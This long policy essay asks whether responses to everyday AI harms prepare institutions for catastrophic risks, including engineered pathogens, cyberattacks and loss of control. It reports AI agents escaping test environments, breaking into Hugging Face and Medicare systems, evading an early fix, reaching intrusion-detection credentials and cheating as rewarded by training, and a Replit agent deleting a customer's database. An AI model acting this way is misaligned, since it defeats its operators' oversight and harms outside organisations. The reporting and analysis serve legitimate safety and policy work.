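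A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that its chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents often act too quickly and do too much for people to supervise in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked for more public reporting on incidents and on how well safeguards work. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

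Members of Congress have since proposed several laws:

- The House "kill switch" bill. Only two days after OpenAI admitted its role, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced it before the November elections as part of a push for stronger federal oversight, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026).
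- The ROOT CAUSE Act. Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced it on 18 November. It would create a board within the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to investigate major cyber and AI incidents and recommend improvements.

The ROOT CAUSE Act comes closest to what METR asked for. The board it would create could not regulate anyone or assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot regulate airlines either, but its recommendations carry weight because it investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings. A larger concern is the new board's remit, which is significant incidents affecting American organisations. OpenAI's agents had done no known harm to outsiders when staff first saw them misbehaving in May, so the board might never have examined that early stage, when stopping them would have been easiest.

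Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a broader framework on 7 October, according to MeriTalk. It would have NIST write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and it mentions agents that escape from test environments. Developers would have to report any loss of control over an agent. Cantwell also wants a direct line to China for AI emergencies, like the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow.

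None of this was law in early December. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas a final law should contain, or on whether it should override state rules. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that Congress hasn't passed by the time its new term starts in January. Legislators took two days to propose an off switch, but more than four months later the government still doesn't have one. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

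### Was this practice for loss of control?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. One of the METR and Redwood investigators wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one the world gets.

The attack fits the first half of the definition of loss of control because the agents acted against their operators' wishes. It partly fits the second half too. OpenAI tried to correct the problem in early July, but the agents found another way out within days. They also reached credentials for a tool that OpenAI uses to detect intruders, which put the responders in some danger of becoming victims. Institutions don't gain experience with this kind of situation from chatbot lawsuits or rules about flattery.

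Sceptics see a more ordinary failure. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who say they have no special expertise in AI, find little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They say that OpenAI's training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that the company then gave the agents impossible tasks and a huge computing budget in a badly secured environment, with its standard safeguards off. They add that every high-profile incident has involved models in settings designed to test their limits. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security professionals, similarly argues that the lessons are old, such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new.

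OpenAI's own figures support some of this. It found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test when they had the same instructions and software as in ChatGPT. OpenAI also confirmed that its training had reinforced some of the cheating.

But the Medicare agent had been researching medical spending, so the problem is not confined to tests of hacking. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers to finish a task does the same damage whether or not it has anything like a will of its own. If training rewards undetected cheating, more capable models will probably learn better ways to cheat, and better security alone would not remove the cause. The sceptics are right that much of the remedy is familiar. Institutions have decades of experience with computer security, which should help them apply what they learn from today's harms to catastrophic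 risks.

A more serious limitation is that OpenAI's account describes no resistance when staff began shutting down the tests. The company controlled the computers and the model, so it could stop the tests once it understood what was happening. The episode gave good practice in noticing a misbehaving system and informing others, but almost none in stopping one that hides, copies itself elsewhere or fights back. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that stopping such a system is the part that matters, and that nobody can rehearse it safely.

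The response also depended heavily on companies' goodwill. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it chose to search its past runs, and by October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on such reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Unless legislators also required companies to search for breaches, a less careful developer could legally avoid reporting them by not looking.

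## What exists for weapons risks and loss of control

If the practice argument is right, some of the defences against engineered pathogens and runaway AI systems should have developed from work on scams, schoolwork or chatbots. One way to test this is to compare what each risk requires with what governments and companies had in place by early December 2026.

| | Engineered pathogen | Attack on essential computer systems | Loss of control |
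|---|---|---|---|
| Make it harder | Safeguards in AI models; checks on DNA orders | Defenders who find and fix flaws first | Secure test environments; limits on what agents can reach |
| Notice it | Outbreak detection | Network monitoring; shared threat information | Monitoring of agents; incident reports |
| Limit the damage | Vaccines, drugs, protective equipment | Backups and repair teams | Shutdown powers; emergency plans; channels between governments |

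AI specialists think the danger will remain high even if institutions do more. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in late 2025 how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. Even assuming practical steps to reduce the risks, the specialists gave all 24 more than a 5% chance and five of them more than 10%. Two of those five were weapons and cyberattacks, and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. But $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, a much lower bar than a million deaths, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

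### Biological weapons

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous questions about biology. Some also use classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous content the model fails to refuse. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards of this kind for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions two months later.

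Both companies acted under safety frameworks they had written for catastrophic risks. Companies also filter everyday spam and abuse, so some of the engineering behind these safeguards probably came from ordinary moderation. But users can remove the safeguards from any model they can download. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that China's AI industry relies more on open models, which makes it harder to govern this way.

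How much these safeguards matter depends on how much a chatbot helps someone in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the one randomised trial of this. Between June and August 2025, researchers assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or only ordinary internet resources. The novices attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

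The trial is reassuring about mid-2025 models, but it is not conclusive for newer ones, which are much more capable. Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant. And because the participants were novices, the trial provides little evidence about how much AI would help a trained biologist.

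Someone who designs a pathogen on a computer still needs physical DNA or RNA, often from a company that makes it to order. A company that screens its orders verifies the customer and compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, but a buyer can still order from one that doesn't screen carefully.

The Trump administration promised in 2025 to replace the Biden-era screening framework with a more enforceable one, but did little for about a year, according to ChinaTalk. In June 2026, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed an open letter asking the United States to make screening compulsory. On 5 November, the government made screening a condition of federal research funding. Researchers who receive this funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers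 that check customers and orders, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which summarises a report in Science. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

Biosecurity specialists told Science that the policy was a real step forward but had several gaps. It covers only sequences of 50 bases (the letters of the genetic code) or more, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split an order among suppliers to avoid it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States and only to new machines, and laboratories already own many older ones. NIST, the standards agency, has to run the scheme without a matching budget.

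The policy also leaves out buyers without federal grants. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close this gap with an existing text. ChinaTalk describes a Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and a narrower House bill.

Screening also has to keep up with AI, because it has mostly checked for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, and AI design tools can produce proteins that do the same harm with quite different sequences. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that redesigned toxins could get past screening software, and they worked with suppliers on a patch before publishing, as security researchers do with software flaws. A US standard was due to switch from screening for resemblance to screening for function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days earlier, Ram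 (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not yet issued the guidance it had promised suppliers.

Outside the United States, screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders is mostly voluntary or still a proposal. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers. That depends heavily on whether Chinese suppliers, about 34% of the world's total by ChinaTalk's count, follow those rules. Biosecurity specialists worried about weapons built the case for screening and AI companies joined them later, while work on chatbots or fraud seems to have contributed nothing.

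If a pathogen spreads, governments will rely mainly on what they built for natural outbreaks and older fears of bioterrorism. The United States has kept a national stockpile of medical supplies since 1999, and many countries began testing sewage for viruses during COVID-19. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran crisis exercises on AI-aided biological threats for the research organisation RAND. Their proposals in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* include better biological surveillance and early warning. The OpenAI Foundation's money for pandemic resilience could help with this, though COVID-19 showed that equipment and plans don't guarantee a good response.

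### Cyberattacks on essential services

Experience with everyday harms is most useful against cyberattacks, because thieves and saboteurs often exploit the same weaknesses. But AI is making those weaknesses easier to exploit. OpenAI's models solved 27% of a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and 76% in November, according to the company's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The company then said it would offer defenders of computer systems access to stronger capabilities than other users get.

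OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the programme, called Trusted Access for Cyber. Higher tiers give users more powerful or less restricted models but require stricter checks on their identity, purpose and security. OpenAI monitors how they use the models and can withdraw access. It decided against limiting such models to a few approved partners, arguing that criminals can already do real harm with weaker ones. However, each additional approved user gives attackers another account to steal.

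Many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't run these models themselves. OpenAI plans to reach them through security companies and programmes supported by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The hospitals, schools and utilities will also need people to fix the flaws the models find. Suppose a water company learns of 30 flaws a month and its technicians can fix 40. If an AI scanner raises the number found to 100, the backlog grows by 60 a month. Finding a flaw doesn't make the company safer until someone fixes it, and attackers with a similar scanner can find it too.

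OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter, concedes that security teams for critical infrastructure have long had too few resources, and asks governments to fund understaffed essential services. Operators can't patch some older systems without interrupting service, so they have to protect those systems in other ways.

Most of this comes from older computer security, including the channels OpenAI wants to use for sharing information about threats. But OpenAI also learns how attackers behave by watching for everyday abuse of its products, and its checks on users resemble banks' checks on customers. This is a reasonable example of work on today's harms helping to prepare for catastrophic ones, though it would help less against a well-resourced state using its own models.

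### Emergency plans for loss of control

Institutions are least prepared for loss of control. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and developers lacked a common way to analyse the risk and had not agreed on the best warning signs or on when an incident should trigger an emergency response. A year later, OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving for weeks before the Hugging Face breach but did not treat this as an emergency. Somani and colleagues recommend shared definitions, regular exercises and mandatory reporting. They also warn that firewalls and malware detection may not contain an AI system that has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

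Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds that California's SB 53, a US Senate bill and the EU's Code of Practice all use the term "loss of control", but that there is no shared understanding of what it means in practice. Two agencies could therefore disagree about whether the same incident called for emergency measures.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests planning around what a government must be able to do, because the likelihoods of different AI disasters are too uncertain to compare. Britain already assesses its response capabilities for other national risks. For AI, a government might ask whether it could identify the developer of a runaway agent, reach someone there at night and get a cloud provider to cut off the agent's computers. The paper found no existing resource that connects a wide range of AI scenarios to the capabilities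 needed to respond to them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) offers a framework for responding after control is lost, a stage that little earlier work covers.

People worried about catastrophe developed these plans, borrowing from older fields. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early American proposal, drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. China could add AI to an emergency system it built after SARS, which divides the work into preparation, early warning, response and recovery. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for AI risk warning and emergency response systems, and a national AI safety framework now includes preventing loss of control among its principles.

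Officials have begun to practise responding to AI crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants acted as the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response. In 2026, RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila organised exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). Such exercises let officials practise decisions they would otherwise face for the first time in a crisis, but discussion can't show whether engineers could stop the AI system.

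### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A runaway AI system or an engineered virus could cross borders quickly, and one government might mistake another's accident for an attack. On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline and says the agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter AI regulation. The summer's incidents with AI agents probably made the agreement more urgent.

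US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China would be able to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments were still developing the channel for these warnings on 12 November. Later that month, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

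A hotline is useful only if governments know what to report. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways to report them, but it isn't a regulator and can't enforce its recommendations. China's government has broad authority over its companies but divides AI oversight among several agencies, with no central body for testing models. Ordinary reporting rules would help by giving officials information to pass on.

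### How many countries could respond

The broadest survey of national preparations is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to the Chinese government. Its researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions in each of 24 countries, 13 of them rich. They used the answers to grade each country from S (the best) to D on 22 indicators, and counted an S or an A as a "relatively stable" arrangement. The survey covers laws and institutions as of 31 August 2026, and official actions since January 2024.

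| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring AI risks | 67% (16 countries) |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 29% (7) |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 25% (6) |
| Controlling how AI is deployed | 21% (5) |

Most of these governments monitor AI risks, but far fewer have reliable ways to learn about specific incidents or to intervene. For a top grade on incident reporting, a country needed an official channel, a legal duty to report and evidence that officials had handled a real case. Despite the indicator's name, it did not have to cover near misses, so fewer than six countries may collect reports of them.

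The survey probably understates what some countries could do. Governments may keep emergency plans secret, and the researchers gave no credit for general cybersecurity rules that don't mention AI. A country with an excellent computer emergency team could therefore score badly, even though that team would be among the first to respond to a runaway agent.

Experience with ordinary harms may have helped countries most with controlling deployment. A country could earn a top grade only if it had suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system, and decisions by privacy and consumer agencies could count. For example, Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 over its handling of personal data. Such cases give officials practice in ordering a company to stop. But people could still download DeepSeek's models and run them.

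### Developers without a common plan

AI companies haven't agreed on how to respond together either. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that their safety policies focus on prevention, such as testing models and setting conditions for release, and hardly cover what developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would do together if prevention failed. The policies also treat each hazard separately, so it is unclear who would act if, for instance, a model copied itself out of a laboratory but failed to improve itself.

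Mengesha attributes this to incentives. A company that prepares for emergencies pays the full cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. In experiments where groups must contribute money to avoid a shared disaster, cooperation collapses when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Mengesha's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how badly companies would coordinate, but the slow response to the Hugging Face breach fits it well.

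Other fields developed ways to coordinate over decades of practice. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents. Mengesha doubts that AI governance can develop the same way, because the harm may be greater and the time to respond shorter, which makes learning by doing undesirable or impossible. This objection directly contradicts the practice argument, but it is weaker for the smaller agent incidents of 2026, which left companies time to change their procedures.

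Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and companies and agencies would file their planned response to each, including what would trigger it and the resources they had set aside. If a developer expected a cloud provider to cut off a runaway agent within an hour, but the provider's plan required a court order first, the registry's staff could spot the conflict before an emergency. Companies might also have to post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha expects companies to resist because binding commitments would limit their freedom to respond to competitors.

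## Familiarity, false alarms and political attention

Companies and governments pay for emergency plans only if enough people believe the emergency could happen. People who see chatbots make mistakes every day without disaster may stop believing warnings about AI. Everyday harms could also take up attention that politicians would otherwise give to larger ones, or they could get politicians interested in AI in the first place.

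### Why a lucky escape feels like safety

Habituation is a weakening response to a warning or hazard after repeated exposure without serious harm. Some habituation is reasonable. Suppose nobody knows whether driving through a certain kind of storm destroys a vehicle 10% or 40% of the time, and both seem equally likely. The best estimate of the risk is 25%. It falls to 22% after one safe trip and to about 13.5% after five, because safe trips are more likely if the true risk is 10%.

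But people also relax when they have learned nothing new, as Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University showed in a series of experiments. Their definition of a near miss is narrower than the usual one and covers only events in which chance, not a safeguard, prevented the harm.

In the first experiment of *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated the manager of a space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that it had escaped failure by luck. The lucky manager's ratings were similar to the successful manager's and much better than the failed manager's, although the last two differed only in luck.

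In the second experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and chose between driving through a dust storm and stopping to protect the wheels. The two groups' instructions differed only in a paragraph telling one group that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed. Both groups knew the probability that the storm would wreck the rover, so the extra paragraph should not have affected their choice. By the researchers' later account, about 75% of the group that read it drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had lowered the risk people felt without changing the risk they could calculate.

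The same thing happened with more familiar hazards. In Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, people who had escaped flood damage by chance in an imagined scenario bought less flood insurance than others, and some bought none. People who had escaped a hurricane by chance were less willing to evacuate from the next one. According to Newswise, participants who specialized in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same mistake as the general public. Expertise in risk therefore offers little protection against this mistake, which matters for regulators who rely on expert staff to stay vigilant.

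These decisions are about imaginary rovers and storms, but field data from the 1970s suggest that people are no more careful when their own homes are at stake, at least with insurance. Some American homeowners let their flood policies lapse after years without damage.

### When a near miss raises caution

A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with scenarios about a household facing a hurricane, a cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not happen took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

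In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if it seems to confirm that people are safe, as when a hurricane turns away from a town at the last moment. She calls it "vulnerable" if it makes people imagine the damage happening to them, as when the hurricane drops a tree on a neighbour's car. She thinks the two kinds differ mainly in how bad people then expect the consequences to be, and hardly in how likely they think the event is.

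*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) examined why near misses can make people less likely to protect themselves. It compared people who read about a harmless near miss, people who read about one with obvious signs of damage, and people who read about neither. Only the harmless near miss made people less likely to protect themselves. It also made them more optimistic in general, which explained part of the effect. Their appetite for risk did not change, which means that cautious people can also be lulled.

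The AI incidents of 2026 can be read as signs of resilience or as warnings. Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare breach as low, treating it as a resilient near miss. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", which prompts people to think about what could have happened. The incident in which Replit's agent deleted a customer's database probably seemed less alarming once the customer had restored the data, though the agent had behaved just as badly.

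If the experiments are a good guide, the public account of an incident matters almost as much as the incident. A report that lists the damage and the company's assurance that it has fixed the flaw will tend to reassure people, while one that explains how close the agents came to something worse should make them more careful. METR's idea of a full investigation includes asking whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, which a company has most reason to leave out.

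### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

In the experiments, the danger was real and luck prevented the harm. Warnings can also be false alarms, where the danger never arrives. Forecasters have long feared that too many false alarms will lead people to ignore the next warning. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect, and the evidence for it from real storms is mixed.

In July 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast less than two months later. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked residents how they had decided whether to leave before Fran, and found that the unnecessary evacuation for Bertha had only a minor influence on their decisions.

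Tornado warnings are a harder test because about 75% of American ones are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) compared survey answers from 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States with the false-alarm rates in their counties. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they took shelter or other precautions. They also overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Oddly, people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves.

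By contrast, an analysis of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 found that they killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. Both findings could be right. People who say in a survey that they take shelter may be slower to do so in practice, and a delay of a few minutes can be fatal in a tornado. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the analysis missed, such as how many people live in mobile homes.

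False alarms can do harm, but the effect is clearly not as simple as the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. People seem to forgive a false alarm if they understand why the forecaster raised it and the precaution was easy, such as going down to the basement for 20 minutes. Halting the training of an AI model for months is expensive, so companies and governments may be much less forgiving of a false alarm about AI.

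### GPT-2, the warning that looked false

People learn within an hour whether a tornado warning was right, but a warning about AI can go unconfirmed for years. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is the best-known AI warning that later looked false.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage a user gave it, sometimes convincingly for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse, so at first it published only a much smaller version. Some researchers accused it of scaremongering or seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August while outside researchers studied possible misuse. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released its own full model in November and said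 it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The warning was wrong about GPT-2, and Altman's word "misplaced" is fair. But OpenAI said at the time that it was not sure the decision was right and described it as an experiment. The company was also roughly right about the technology, since the harms it named arrived later with better models. Criminals now use AI to impersonate executives and write phishing emails.

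People can draw two lessons from this. The first, which Altman says OpenAI learned, is that gradual release is a good way to find out what a model does. GPT-2 was itself released gradually, so the experience supports him. The second, that fears about new models are usually exaggerated, is tempting but much less safe. GPT-2 often couldn't keep a story coherent for a full page, so the fact that it did little harm is almost no evidence about the risks of a model that can break into another company's servers.

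The same problem affects everyone who uses chatbots. In the storm example, each safe trip was evidence about the next because the storms were all of one kind. Hundreds of millions of uneventful conversations are good evidence that today's chatbots seldom cause disasters, but weak evidence about models that can do things today's chatbots can't. A politician who says that the experts were wrong about GPT-2 makes the same mistake as a town that expects a small flood because its last one was small.

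Warnings about AI also come from companies with an interest in seeming powerful, which gives people a reason to discount the warnings even when they are true. Critics doubted even the World Health Organization, which had no product to sell, after the 2009 influenza pandemic.

### What the polls show

American polls mostly show concern about AI rising, then changing little, as chatbots became ordinary. If familiarity made people complacent, concern should have fallen. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. That question covers every kind of worry, but YouGov asked specifically about the possibility that AI might end the human race. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about this, compared with 43% in mid-2025.

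Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also found little change in polls on loss of control, with around 60% of people concerned. Some campaigners cite a fall from 67% to 36% in two years and attribute it to the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit where Trippenbach and Scala work. Seismic ran its own survey in June 2025, so the two-year fall must come from a comparison with another poll, which may have asked a different question. Answers to polls on AI depend heavily on wording, and only repeating the same question can show a trend.

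The absence of a clear fall is some evidence against habituation, but people can keep giving a pollster the same answer while thinking about the subject less and less. When Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The AI summit at Bletchley Park that November barely showed up in the search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news outlets were heavily covering Adam Raine's suicide.

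The break-ins of July 2026 were the first widely reported case of AI systems acting against their operators' wishes on a large scale, so they should have been a good test of whether people still respond to warnings. Support for regulation had little room to rise, because Gallup had found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety even if these slowed development. But the break-ins could change how much people cared. To measure that, pollsters would need to take a question they had asked before July and repeat it in the same words after the headlines had faded. A poll taken during the news coverage would mostly measure people's immediate reaction to it.

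The bills and hearings that followed the break-ins show that attention rose, at least among politicians, but it is too early to tell whether that attention will last longer than it did in May 2023.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

People who work on bias, surveillance and labour rights have long complained that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

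In three preregistered survey experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Some saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some saw headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and others saw headlines about its benefits. The participants then said how concerned they were about various risks.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. People worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. These results do not support the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from immediate harms, at least in the short term.

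The practice argument raises the opposite worry, that a public busy with cheating, scams and companion chatbots will neglect catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's result is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of concern to divide among AI's risks. But it can't rule out neglect, because participants were already more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, and the smaller worry may be easier to push aside. Reading a few headlines, as participants did, is also very different from following years of news about chatbots.

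A more serious limitation is that participants can tick "very concerned" for every risk on the list, whereas a legislature has a limited number of committee hearings and a regulator has limited staff. The EU's AI Office, for example, has to use the same small team to handle both missing training-data summaries and escaped agents. Ordinary harms could therefore crowd out catastrophic risks inside institutions even if they don't make individuals less concerned about those risks.

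### Campaigning through everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues think that campaigners should use the public's interest in everyday harms instead of fighting it. They give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that resemble their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that these reasons come from research on other subjects and that nobody has tested them directly for AI.

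In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to test 18 short messages about six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages at random and asked which was the most compelling reason to act and which the least. Every message appeared about 3,500 times, enough to rank them fairly reliably.

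Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children came next and varied least from one message to another. Weapons of mass destruction ranked somewhere in the middle and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and reached fourth place only among people aged 18 to 24.

This method forces people to choose between messages, so it is good at ranking them but doesn't measure how persuasive any of them is. Even the top-ranked message might persuade few people. Focus groups gave another reason for caution about it, because participants who worried about their jobs seldom connected this to politics and thought it was up to them to retrain.

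A British trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and gave them the chance to sign a real petition for AI regulation. More than a quarter signed. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58 and human extinction 14. The ranking differs from the American one, but extinction came last in both.

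Neither result shows that the public is indifferent to catastrophe. In the American test, messages about weapons did noticeably better than messages about extinction, and an engineered virus could be among the worst outcomes. Extinction messages may have done worse partly because extinction is abstract. A warning about an AI-aided attack cutting power to a named hospital might do much better, but neither study reports testing one.

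The more important claim in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* is that public anger over chatbots and suicide, once mobilised, could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single political cause. They stress that this would not happen automatically for AI. Campaigns could stall at age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans, which would "pacify public concern without building institutional capacity".

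They also argue that mobilisation around everyday harms is necessary, because politicians won't defy the industry without it. That seems too strong. Britain set up its AI taskforce, the EU added a tier for the most capable models and California passed SB 53, all without a mass movement over chatbots. These measures came mostly from officials, researchers and a few legislators. Public pressure may matter more for what comes next, since the industry has more to lose from a power to halt training than from a voluntary institute.

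### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

A different approach is to leave the public out for now and get the experts to cooperate. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) was written when AI policy researchers seemed split between those worried about present problems and those worried about far more capable systems. Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would treat a divided field as rival interest groups.

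They borrowed a solution from constitutional law called an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons and postpone arguing about them. It suits urgent practical problems where the disagreement is unlikely to end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example, because its drafters agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

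Historical cases give the argument some support. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, which helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public quarrel in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think the field lost a chance to get politicians interested in responsible development. These are three or four chosen cases, including the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, so they illustrate the argument more than they test it.

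Stix and Maas suggest several policies that both camps could support: norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation, and rules against hidden manipulation of citizens. The question of publishing norms had come up with GPT-2. Someone worried about spam and someone worried about a future superintelligence could both want researchers to consider misuse before they publish.

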